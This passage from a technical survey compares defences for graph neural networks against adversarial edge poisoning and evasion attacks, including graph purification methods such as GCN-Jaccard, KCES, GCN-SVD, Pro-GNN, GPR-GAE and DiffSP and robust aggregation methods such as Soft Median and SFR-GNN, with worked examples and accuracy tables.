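| Graph | Nodes | Entries in $U$ | Memory at 4 bytes per entry | Time relative to Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
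| Cora | 2,708 | 7.3 million | 29 megabytes | 1 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 389 million | 1.6 gigabytes | about 390 |
| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 5.8 trillion | 23 terabytes | about 700 million |

These figures are calculated from the node counts. Computing all the eigenvectors is easy for Cora and manageable for PubMed, but infeasible for ogbn-products without a different method. Using only some of the eigenvectors would reduce the computation, but the published design uses all of them, and its accuracy with fewer is unknown. The standard GCN layer avoids this problem because it doesn't compute eigenvectors.

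A search found no independent replications of AN-GCN, so its reported accuracies rest on one group's work. *Graph Agent Network*, by the same first author, returns to using the observed edges. Each node is a small model that has access only to its direct neighbours and exchanges learned functions with them. The nodes then use what they have learned to estimate whether two sets of features are likely to belong to linked nodes, and flag edges that seem implausible. This method treats the observed graph as evidence that needs correcting, whereas AN-GCN was meant to work without it after training.

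## Replacing the observed graph with a cleaned or rebuilt one

Graph purification adds a step before the classifier that replaces the observed adjacency matrix $A'$, which an attacker may have altered, with a new matrix $S$. Unlike AN-GCN, most purification methods still use the current edges, so they can benefit from new genuine links. However, they are not automatically immune to false edges, because they must tell them from genuine ones, and each method relies on some assumption about what genuine edges look like.

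The methods rely on the observed edges to different degrees. GCN-Jaccard and KCES delete suspicious edges and keep the rest. GCN-SVD recomputes every edge weight from the graph's main patterns. Pro-GNN starts from the observed graph and learns a new one, while SLAPS can build one from the node features alone. GPR-GAE and DiffSP train on a clean graph and then correct an attacked one.

In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on graphs that Metattack had poisoned by changing up to 25% of the edges. The time and memory in the table are for PubMed with a 10% budget, and the time includes 200 passes of classifier training.

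| Method | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 83.7 | 53.1 | 85.7 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 82.7 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| KCES | 84.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| GCN-SVD | 78.2 | 61.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.2 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 72.1 | 7,340 | 17.5 |
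| GPR-GAE | 84.5 | 56.2 | 85.1 | 48.3 | 24.6 | 3.5 |

Jia and colleagues proposed KCES, so the figures for the other defences come from a competitor.

### GCN-Jaccard: deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard, from 2019, compares the words of two linked papers:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{\text{number of words in both papers}}{\text{number of words in either paper}}.$$

The method deletes the edge between $u$ and $v$ if $J(u,v)$ is below a threshold. Two papers with 20 vocabulary words each have a similarity of $5/35 = 0.14$ if they share five words and $1/39 = 0.03$ if they share one. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) used a threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, the method keeps an edge between papers that share a word unless they use more than 100 different vocabulary words between them, so it deletes few edges except those between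 papers with no shared words.

In the table, this simple rule loses one point of accuracy on clean Cora, gains half a point on clean PubMed, and recovers most of the accuracy lost to Metattack. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TopFeaRe* that linked nodes differ more in their features after Metattack than before, which is why a rule that looks for dissimilar neighbours finds many of the false edges.

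The rule catches fewer of the edges added by other attacks. Lee and Park trained on a clean graph and then attacked it with PRBCD, which uses gradients to choose edges and saves memory by considering a random block of candidates at a time. On PubMed, GCN-Jaccard reached only 46.4%, compared with 37.1% for an undefended GCN. PubMed has a vocabulary of 500 words, so few pairs of papers may be dissimilar enough to fall below the threshold. The two experiments also differ in their splits and attack timing, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

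The method fails if features do not show which nodes belong together. PolBlogs, a graph of links between political blogs, has no ready-made features. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, measured 51.0% accuracy for GCN-Jaccard on PolBlogs under an attack called MinMax, compared with 87.0% for a GCN with no defence. PolBlogs has two classes, so 51.0% is about as accurate as guessing. A common substitute for missing features gives each node a vector with a single 1 in its own position. No two nodes then share a feature, so the rule deletes every edge.

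Graphs with low homophily pose a milder version of this problem, because their genuine edges often join dissimilar nodes. Deleting those edges does harm only if they were helping the GCN. On clean Flickr, Jia and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.2% for a plain GCN and 74.0% for GCN-Jaccard. Many of Flickr's edges evidently lower a GCN's accuracy, much as edges in the Texas graph do. An MLP baseline would show whether the remaining edges are worth keeping.

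### KCES: deleting edges with a high complexity score

KCES also deletes edges, but it ranks them by how much each one affects a measure of how hard the graph is to learn. It averages every node's features with its neighbours', as a GCN layer does, and scales each result to length 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two nodes after this step, KCES computes

$$H_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}\,(\pi - \arccos s_{ij})}{2\pi}, \qquad \mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2}{N}\, y^\top H^{-1} y,$$

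where $y$ contains a number for each node's class. GKC stands for graph kernel complexity. It is low when similar nodes share a class and high when they don't, and its square root appears in an upper bound on the test error of a wide two-layer GNN. The score of an edge is the absolute change in GKC when that edge is removed:

$$\mathrm{KC}(i,j) = \left|\mathrm{GKC} - \mathrm{GKC}_{\text{without edge } ij}\right|.$$

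The true classes are mostly unknown, so KCES uses k-means clusters of the nodes instead. It then deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

In a graph of just two nodes, an edge between them might raise their similarity from 0.2 to 0.9. If the nodes belong to different clusters, coded +1 and −1, GKC rises from 4.5 to 17.5 and the edge scores 12.9. If they belong to the same cluster, GKC falls from 3.6 to 2.3 and the edge scores 1.3. An attacker's edge between two classes therefore tends to score higher than a genuine edge within one. But because the score is the absolute value of the change, an edge that helps a great deal can also score high.

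The theory does not actually recommend deleting the high-scoring edges. The bound on the test error after deleting an edge is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KC}(i,j)} + \text{a small term},$$

which gets worse as the score of the deleted edge increases. In the first version, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, argued that edges with high scores tend to harm the model. The 2026 version instead accepts that such edges need not be harmful in a clean graph, and rests the case on experiments. Those are clear for the attacks tested. On poisoned Cora and PubMed, deleting the highest-scoring edges raised or preserved accuracy, deleting the lowest-scoring ones lowered it substantially, and random deletion fell in between.

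KCES has the highest accuracy under attack in the table, and on PubMed it does slightly better on the poisoned graph than on the clean one. One reason for caution is that Jia and colleagues chose the share of edges to delete, between 10% and 90%, by validation accuracy for each setting, which lets the defence adapt to the strength of the attack. Another is that in a separate test with the same attack and budget, accuracy on Cora ranged from 79.9% to 81.3% as the number of clusters varied from 2 to 30, below the 83.0% in the main results.

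KCES also depends on the cluster labels to separate genuine edges from false ones. On a graph with low homophily, many genuine edges cross between clusters, so KCES could misclassify them as attacks. But it relies less on the original features than GCN-Jaccard does. Even if each node's only feature is a unique identifier, averaging produces features that record its neighbours, and k-means can group nodes that share neighbours. On PolBlogs under Metattack, KCES scored 82.7%, compared with 63.1% for the undefended GCN.

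An exact implementation would recompute and invert a matrix for every edge. KCES instead works on the small part of the graph around each edge and updates the existing inverse. This lets it scale to ogbn-arxiv, where it reached 69.3% accuracy on the clean graph and 58.6% after PRBCD changed 10% of the edges.

### GCN-SVD: keeping the leading singular components

GCN-SVD, from 2020, is based on the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns:

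$$A' = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest, and the method keeps only the first $r$ patterns. The patterns with the largest singular values usually describe broad structure such as communities, while a stray edge between communities mostly shows up in those with smaller values. Fan and colleagues found that Metattack raises the rank (the number of nonzero singular values) of the adjacency matrix on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer.

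A graph of six nodes shows the effect. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 all link to one another, as do nodes 4, 5 and 6, and every node has an edge to itself. The matrix has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 3. An attacker then joins nodes 3 and 4. The singular values become 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59, and keeping the first two gives these weights:

| Pair of nodes | Weight in the attacked graph | Weight after purification |
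|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, genuine edge | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 3, genuine edge | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4, false edge | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 4, no edge | 0 | 0.21 |

Purification nearly halves the weight of the false edge and barely changes the genuine ones. It also creates a weak link between nodes 1 and 4, which were never connected.

An attacker can exploit GCN-SVD by adding edges that together form a broad pattern. If node 3 is joined to all of nodes 4, 5 and 6, the first two patterns retain 89% of the weight of each false edge, compared with 56% for the single false edge. The added edges change the leading components, which the method is designed to preserve.

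The approximation also lowers accuracy on clean graphs, because unusual genuine edges are as hard to describe with a few patterns as false ones. GCN-SVD loses 5.5 points on clean Cora in the table, and in Lee and Park's experiments it loses 4.8 points on Citeseer and 4.4 on PubMed. When Luo, Sun and colleagues changed Cora's edges at random, GCN-SVD scored 62.5%, below the undefended GCN's 70.4%.

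Memory is another limit, since $S$ has a nonzero entry for almost every pair of nodes. For ogbn-arxiv, with 169,343 nodes, $S$ would have 28.7 billion entries and take up 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. Lee and Park ran out of memory on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes.

### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the classifier together

GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD finish cleaning the graph before the classifier sees it, so they can't find out whether their changes help with classification. Pro-GNN, from 2020, learns the new graph $S$ and the weights $\theta$ of the GNN at the same time, by minimising

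$$\lVert A' - S\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert S\rVert_1 + \beta \lVert S\rVert_* + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}\left(X^\top \hat{L}_S X\right) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(\theta, S).$$

The matrix $S$ has to be symmetric, with entries between 0 and 1. Each term favours a different property:

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the new graph |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert A' - S\rVert_F^2$ | Squared differences from the observed graph | Keeps observed edges |
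| $\lVert S\rVert_1$ | Sum of all edge weights | Removes weak edges |
| $\lVert S\rVert_*$ | Sum of the singular values | Favours a few broad patterns |
| $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L}_S X)$ | Feature differences across edges, multiplied by edge weight | Weakens edges between dissimilar nodes |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ | Classification loss on labelled nodes | Keeps edges that help with the task |

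The matrix $\hat{L}_S$ is a normalised Laplacian of the new graph. The positive numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the other terms relative to the first.

The one-number example from the start shows how the first and fourth terms trade off. If we ignore the other terms and the normalisation by degree, an edge of weight $w$ between nodes with features $a$ and $b$ contributes

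$$2(1-w)^2 + \lambda w (a-b)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 1 - \lambda(a-b)^2/4$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the genuine edge between +0.4 and +0.6 keeps a weight of 0.995, while the false edge between +0.4 and −2.0 drops to 0.28.

The third term works like GCN-SVD but without a fixed cut-off. In the six-node graph, the false edge between nodes 3 and 4 raises the sum of the singular values from 6 to 7.46, while the genuine edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers it from 6.83 to 6.

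In the table, Pro-GNN has the highest clean accuracy on Cora, at 85.2%. Under Metattack, it improves on the undefended GCN by 10 points on Cora and 26 on PubMed, but both pruning methods do much better with less computation. Pro-GNN combines several assumptions, but this does not protect it when all of them fail. On PolBlogs, which has no informative features, it scored 60.7% under MinMax, below the undefended GCN's 70.1%. Fan and colleagues object that the relative weights of its terms are set by hand, so the graph structure and the features remain separate constraints instead of influencing each other.

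Training alternates between improving the graph and improving the classifier, and the third term requires repeated singular value decompositions. Training took about two hours on PubMed, compared with 2.3 seconds for a plain GCN, and ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv.

### SLAPS: building the graph from features

A defender who does not trust the observed edges at all can build new ones. The simplest way is to link each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar features. SLAPS (Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi, 2021) learns which similarities matter. A small neural network transforms the features, each node gets edges to its nearest neighbours in the transformed space, and a GCN classifies the nodes on the resulting graph.

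Labels alone are too little to train this network when they are scarce. A two-layer GCN only learns about an edge from the label loss if the edge lies within two steps of a labelled node, and many candidate edges do not. SLAPS therefore adds a second task, in which another GNN has to recover deliberately corrupted features with the help of the new graph:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{recover}}.$$

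An edge between related nodes makes recovery easier, so the second loss provides information about edges far from any label.

If the new graph depends only on the features $X$, so does the prediction, and an attacker cannot affect it by changing $A'$ before or after training. This protects better than GLNN does, because GLNN's teacher learns from the observed edges. But SLAPS, like GLNN, cannot tell two accounts with identical profiles apart by their contacts. Any advantage over an MLP comes from averaging over similar nodes and from the extra training task.

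Changing features becomes a more powerful attack when the graph is rebuilt from them, because they then determine the edges as well as each node's content. If the learned transformation ignores some features, an attacker could make a node match the target on the others, so that the two become neighbours, and use the ignored features to influence the target's prediction. Comparing every pair of nodes also takes a lot of computation (ogbn-arxiv has 14.3 billion pairs), but approximate searches can avoid most of the comparisons.

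### GPR-GAE: learning to undo random damage

The methods so far either use fixed assumptions about which edges are genuine or learn this from a graph that may already contain false edges. Lee and Park's GPR-GAE purifier learns from a clean graph instead. It is a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into vectors and then tries to reconstruct its edges. The classifier trains separately on the clean graph, so the purifier does not use the labels.

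Training is self-supervised, because the purifier makes its own exercises by damaging the clean graph at random:

1. Add 1.5 false edges for every genuine one.
2. Hide 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the false ones.
3. Give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.
4. Score every genuine and false edge from 0 to 1, and adjust the purifier so that genuine edges score high and false ones low.

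This version of Citeseer has 3,668 edges, and each training exercise starts with 5,502 false ones. This is deliberately more damage than most attacks would cause. The purifier trains on random false edges instead of those a particular attack would choose, which should make it less dependent on any one attack.

Lee and Park probably did not use the loss printed for the last step. It adds the average of $\log(1 - \hat{A}_{ij})$ over genuine edges to the average of $\log \hat{A}_{ij}$ over false ones, where $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the predicted score. Minimising this pushes scores in the right direction, but it pushes hardest on edges that are already correct and hardly at all on serious mistakes. The usual cross-entropy, with $-\log \hat{A}_{ij}$ for genuine edges and $-\log(1-\hat{A}_{ij})$ for false ones, pushes hardest on serious mistakes and hardly at all on edges that are already correct. A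 second loss term penalises the purifier if it scores an edge differently in its two directions.

### Why GPR-GAE uses several filters

An ordinary GCN is a poor encoder for this task because averaging makes linked nodes look alike, including those joined by false edges. In the one-number example, the target has a score of +0.4 and the attacker's node has −2.0, a difference of 2.4. After each node averages its score with its neighbours' scores, the target has −0.2 and the attacker's node, whose only neighbour is the target, has −0.8. The difference has shrunk to 0.6, so a purifier that keeps edges between similar nodes is more likely to keep the false one.

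GPR-GAE uses eight filters based on generalised PageRank, which weights nodes by their distance from the target. Filter $k$ computes

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, \tilde{A}^m X W, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7.$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, and $W$ is a learned matrix that shortens the feature vectors. The learned number $\gamma_{k,m}$ controls the influence of nodes $m$ steps away. It may be negative, so a filter can subtract the features of a node's direct neighbours and emphasise those of nodes two steps away. Filter 0 preserves the node's own features without averaging. The purifier concatenates the outputs of all eight filters into one vector per node and scores an edge from the vectors of its two endpoints.

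When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier performed poorly, especially under attack. Limiting the filters to two steps also lowered accuracy, but by less.

### Purifying in several steps

At prediction time, GPR-GAE scores the edges of the attacked graph and uses the scores as new edge weights. It then scores the edges again with these weights, because a false edge also distorts the evidence about the edges around it. The general rule is

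$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + a\left(\hat{A}^{(t)} - A^{(t)}\right),$$

where $\hat{A}^{(t)}$ contains the new scores and $a$ is the step size. Lee and Park set $a = 1$ and stop after five steps, or earlier if the weights change by no more than 0.1%. The classifier receives the final weights without rounding them to 0 or 1. The stated running time covers only the edges that are present, so the purifier can weaken false edges but apparently can't restore ones that an attacker has deleted.

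Lee and Park prove that the process converges if the purifier is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two graphs closer together by at least a fixed factor. They measured this factor on 100 pairs of randomly damaged versions of each test graph, and the largest value ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across graphs. At a factor of 0.4, five steps would reduce the distance between two graphs to about 1% of its initial value. The test used random edges, so a deliberate attack might produce a larger factor. Convergence also means only that the weights settle, not necessarily on the clean graph.

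A version with one step and a fixed cut-off was more accurate than the full method on clean Citeseer data but lost much more accuracy under attack.

### Results when the attack comes after training

Lee and Park compared purifiers by choosing changes that would harm an undefended GCN and then giving the altered graph to every method. They set the number of changes allowed as a percentage of the test nodes' edges, so a 25% budget on Cora, with about 270 test nodes, would allow roughly 130 changes. Another purifier, GOOD-AT, trains 20 small networks to recognise false edges produced by an attack on a GCN.

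| Graph | Budget | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GOOD-AT | GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | None | 71.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| Citeseer | 25% | 40.0 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 68.7 |
| Citeseer | 50% | 25.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| PubMed | None | 75.1 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| PubMed | 25% | 37.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| PubMed | 50% | 24.1 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
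| ogbn-arxiv | None | 70.8 | 67.6 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 69.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 25% | 43.1 | 43.9 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 49.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 50% | 33.1 | 35.0 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 42.3 |

GPR-GAE lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the two smaller graphs and keeps accuracy above 66% at the largest attack budget. On ogbn-arxiv, where it was trained on 1% of the edges at a time, it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and helps much less under attack, recovering about six of the 28 points that the GCN loses at a 25% budget. The attack was not designed to counter the purifier, though on Cora GPR-GAE also did well against one that was.

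The extra computation is proportional to the number of edges. With Lee and Park's settings, scoring one edge in one direction takes about a million multiplications, because a layer turns 2,048 numbers into 512. This is feasible for ogbn-arxiv if the purifier processes the edges in batches.

### When the purifier trains on a poisoned graph

GPR-GAE's advantage nearly disappears if the attack comes before training. Jia and colleagues found that under Metattack it beat the undefended GCN by only three points on Cora and two on PubMed. On Flickr, it scored lower than the GCN, 30.9% to 36.9%.

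A likely explanation is that GPR-GAE is trained to treat every edge in its training graph as genuine, so it learns to give the attacker's edges high scores. If Metattack adds one edge for every four genuine ones, a fifth of the edges GPR-GAE learns to preserve are the attacker's. It also learns to reject random edges, but this does not correct the problem, because those edges were not chosen to cause harm.

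Lee and Park claimed robustness only against evasion. Jia and colleagues classify GPR-GAE as a method that refines the graph while the classifier trains, but Lee and Park do not use it that way. The results are therefore a reason for caution about using the purifier without clean data, but they provide little evidence about its value in the intended setting. A defender with a trusted older snapshot of the graph could train the purifier on that snapshot and then use it to clean later versions.

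GCN-Jaccard and KCES do not learn from examples of genuine edges, so they do not need a clean snapshot of the graph. This matters for the shop that retrains every week on its latest purchases.

### DiffSP: removing an attack with noise

Luo, Sun and colleagues built DiffSP, which purifies graphs using a diffusion model, a model that learns to generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. The noise should also obscure the attacker's changes, so that removing the noise produces a cleaner graph. DiffSP trains the classifier and then the diffusion model on clean data, and addresses attacks that come after training.

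The noise adds and removes edges. At a given stage, each pair of nodes keeps its current state with probability $\bar\alpha$, and otherwise is randomly assigned an edge or no edge based on how common edges are in the graph. On Cora, about 0.15% of all pairs have an edge. With $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the process would delete about 2,700 of the 5,429 edges and add about as many at random, so the graph would stay about as sparse.

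Treating all edges in this way would destroy too much genuine information. DiffSP therefore looks for suspicious nodes with a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality. If $r_j$ is the distance from a node to its $j$-th nearest node in the classifier's last hidden layer, the estimate is

$$\Gamma = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

A node with its three nearest nodes at distances 1, 2 and 4 has $\Gamma = 1.4$, while one with distances 3, 3.5 and 4 has $\Gamma = 7.1$. The second node has no other nodes close to it, which DiffSP treats as a sign of an attack. DiffSP scores each edge by multiplying the $\Gamma$ values of its two nodes, and it puts edges with higher scores through more of the noising and denoising process.

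When a diffusion model denoises a graph, it may produce a plausible graph that differs from the original. DiffSP counters this by steering each step towards the attacked graph, assuming that an attack changes only a few edges, but too much steering brings the false edges back. Luo, Sun and colleagues describe the steering quantity as transfer entropy, but their derivation divides two entropies where the definition of conditional entropy subtracts them. Removing the steering still lowered accuracy in their tests, so the steering seems to help despite the faulty derivation.

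On Cora, DiffSP scored 75.0% to 77.8% under six attacks, compared with 49.3% to 70.4% for the undefended GCN. The main results cover only attacked graphs, so they don't show how much accuracy DiffSP loses on a clean one. Under a weak attack that changed edges at random on Amazon Photo, DiffSP scored 84.6% and the undefended GCN 85.4%, which suggests that purification can slightly reduce accuracy when there is little to remove. The researchers explain that random changes often look plausible and can mislead the purifier.

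DiffSP assumes that attacked nodes stand out in the classifier's hidden layer and that the attacked graph is close to the clean one, although it is presented as free of prior assumptions about the graph or the attack. It does not require linked nodes to have similar features or the graph to have low rank. Like GPR-GAE, it needs clean training data.

Running time increases linearly with the number of denoising steps. Each step covers every pair of nodes, and the entropy calculation uses the eigenvalues of an $N \times N$ matrix, so the method as described would be hard to apply to ogbn-arxiv. Luo, Sun and colleagues list faster computation as future work. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) also purifies graphs by diffusion, but it adds a step that uses node features to remove remaining false edges, and it adapts the denoising to whether the attack is targeted or global.

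### Using a language model to judge edges

When nodes have text, a language model can assess whether a link makes sense even if the two texts use different words. In 2024, Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues developed a system that uses GPT-4 to train a smaller language model to identify malicious edges. A second model predicts important edges that are missing. Unlike pruning, this system can restore deleted edges as well as remove added ones.

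The method still depends on the features, because it uses the text to judge which links are plausible. That is reasonable for citations between papers but less so for the Computer graph, whose edges were so valuable because they carried information missing from the product reviews. A language model has little basis for checking such edges.

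## Keeping the edges but limiting what each can change

Any false edge that purification misses enters the classifier. Other defences limit the harm each remaining false edge can do. Some change how a node averages its neighbours, and some change how the network trains or how far across the graph each node can draw information. Others take a vote over many thinned copies of the graph, which is the only one of these approaches that comes with a proof that a prediction will hold.

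### Averages that discount outliers

A plain mean puts no limit on the influence of one neighbour. In the one-number example, moving the false neighbour from −2.0 to −200 would lower the mean from −0.2 to about −50. The median has such a limit, but it ignores most of the information in the other scores. Soft Median, from 2021, is a compromise. It takes a weighted mean in which each node's weight falls with its distance from the median. Leaving out the weights for degree, the new representation of node $i$ is

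$$h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - m_i\rVert / T\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\lVert x_k - m_i\rVert / T\right)}.$$

The sums run over node $i$ and its neighbours, and $m_i$ is their median, calculated separately for each feature. With a very large temperature $T$, all the weights are equal and the result is the mean. With a very small $T$, nearly all the weight goes to the nodes closest to the median.

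The four scores in the example have a median of +0.3. With $T = 0.5$, the weights are as follows.

| Node | Score | Distance from median | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | +0.4 | 0.1 | 0.373 | +0.149 |
| Genuine neighbour | +0.6 | 0.3 | 0.250 | +0.150 |
| Genuine neighbour | +0.2 | 0.1 | 0.373 | +0.075 |
| False neighbour | −2.0 | 2.3 | 0.005 | −0.009 |

The result is +0.36, so the prediction stays A. With $T = 5$ it would be −0.03, and the attack would succeed.

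Adding a second false neighbour at −2.0 lowers the result only to +0.32, but a third lowers it to −1.03, because half of the six scores are then false and the median has moved. An attacker can also do more damage by choosing less extreme nodes. A single false neighbour at −0.2 lowers the result to +0.29, further than a single one at −2.0 does, because it keeps much more of its weight.

GNNGuard, from 2020, compares each neighbour with the target instead of with the median. In simplified form, its weights are

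$$w_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_k s_{ik}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes, replaced by zero if it is below a threshold. Suppose two genuine neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the target and a false one has 0.1. Their weights are 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06, compared with 0.33 each in a plain mean. If the attacker finds a node of the wrong class with a similarity of 0.6, its weight rises to 0.27. GNNGuard thus shares GCN-Jaccard's reliance on similar features, but it can reduce an edge's influence without deleting the edge.

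Medians offer little protection to nodes with few neighbours. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested MedianGCN, which uses the plain median of each feature, on 30 target nodes in Citeseer. It classified 72.2% of them correctly before the attack, 64.7% after Nettack changed one edge per target, and 34.0% after two changes. An ordinary GCN scored 78.9%, 52.7% and 24.0%. After five changes, both scored below 13%. Nodes in this version of Citeseer have 3.6 neighbours on average, so a few false edges can often outnumber the genuine ones. On Cora-ML, under a different attack with five edges per target, MedianGCN scored 24.4% and the GCN 40.0%.

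Soft Median has done better on larger graphs. Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SFR-GNN* on graphs that PRBCD had altered. The versions in the table use graph diffusion (GDC), which adds weighted links from each node to nodes a few steps away. Soft Medoid is an older relative of Soft Median, and SFR-GNN is the method the paper introduces.

| Graph | Edges changed | GCN | Soft Median GDC | Soft Medoid GDC | SFR-GNN |
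|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | None | 66.9 | 64.1 | 57.5 | 67.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 1% | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 | 58.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 5% | 34.6 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 10% | 29.5 | 40.8 | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| ogbn-products | None | 73.5 | 64.3 | Out of memory | 74.0 |
| ogbn-products | 1% | 63.6 | 63.0 | Out of memory | 69.9 |
| ogbn-products | 5% | 49.5 | 59.0 | Out of memory | 59.6 |
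| ogbn-products | 10% | 46.3 | 56.9 | Out of memory | 54.2 |

On ogbn-arxiv, Soft Medoid loses 9.4 points of accuracy on the clean graph but has the highest accuracy under the largest attack. On ogbn-products, Soft Median loses 9.2 points on the clean graph but is 10.6 points more accurate than the GCN at the largest attack budget. Soft Median's clean figure on ogbn-arxiv may be a copying error, because the paper prints the same accuracy and spread for another defence. The experiments used graphs that had already been altered, so the attack was not tailored to any of these methods.

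### SFR-GNN: learning from features before edges

SFR-GNN leaves the averaging step alone and changes the order in which the network learns. In the first stage, a GNN trains on the features with the identity matrix $I$ in place of the adjacency matrix. Each node then has an edge only to itself, so the network is in effect an MLP. In the second stage, training continues from those weights $\theta_p$ with the suspect graph $A'$:

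$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(f_\theta(X, I)\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(f_\theta(X, A')\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(f_\theta(X, A'),\, f_\theta(X_{\text{inter}}, A')\big)\Big].$$

The last term is a contrastive loss. To build $X_{\text{inter}}$, the method replaces each training node's features with the average features of randomly chosen training nodes from other classes, as many as the node has neighbours. The loss trains the network to give a node similar representations with its real features and with the replacements.

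The argument for this design uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that features and edges together carry about the labels $Y$ has two parts:

$$I(X, A'; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(A'; Y \mid X).$$

An attacker who changes only edges can reduce only the second part, what the edges add once the features are known. Ai and colleagues conclude that altered edges are most harmful with the features for which the attacker chose them, and less harmful with any other features $X'$. Training on features first is supposed to separate the altered edges from the features they were chosen for.

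The claim cannot hold for every $X'$. If $X'$ contained the labels themselves, the edges would add no information about them, so $I(A'; Y \mid X')$ would be zero. By the paper's measure, the edges would then be as harmful as possible, yet a classifier with those features would make no mistakes. The trained model also uses the original features and the altered edges together, so a false edge still enters the average with its usual weight. SFR-GNN may learn weights that depend less on neighbours, but it does not limit the effect of any single edge.

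The case for SFR-GNN therefore rests on its results. The table shows accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Method | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | 82.2 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 70.6 | 86.2 | 70.5 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| SFR-GNN | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 85.4 | 84.5 |

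SFR-GNN loses at most 2.3 points and has the best clean accuracy of the three on Cora and Citeseer. Under GraD, another poisoning attack, it scored 79.6% on Cora, 73.4% on Citeseer and 83.4% on PubMed at the same budget. Accuracies under attack vary widely between papers. For example, Pro-GNN's 87.2% on PubMed is 15 points above the figure from Jia and colleagues, who allowed a budget of up to 25%.

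Without its second stage, SFR-GNN is an MLP. Ai and colleagues found that this MLP was the least accurate variant they tried on Cora and Citeseer, even with 20% of the edges changed, so the edges were still useful after the attack. The paper shows this comparison only as a plot. Removing the contrastive loss also lowered accuracy.

That loss needs too much memory for large graphs, so the results for ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products come from a version without it. On these graphs, SFR-GNN is the most accurate method when the attacker changes up to 5% of the edges, but a median-like average is more accurate at 10%.

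The method trains quickly. On Cora, an average training pass took 1.11 milliseconds, compared with 2.32 for the next fastest defence. On ogbn-arxiv, it took 53 milliseconds, compared with 109 for a plain GCN. It can be faster than a GCN because the average includes first-stage passes, which skip the edges.

### Graph Agent Network: a one-hop view for each node

In *Graph Agent Network*, Liu and colleagues train the small model at each node in rounds. In each round, a node receives its direct neighbours' features and learned functions, and a sample of the features of nodes two steps away. It uses these to improve its own three functions, which predict a node's class, the number of neighbours a node should have, and whether two nodes are likely to be linked. Each node also learns an attention weight for each neighbour, which it does not share.

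After training, the network looks for false edges in several steps:

1. An edge becomes suspicious if one of its nodes pays little attention to the other.
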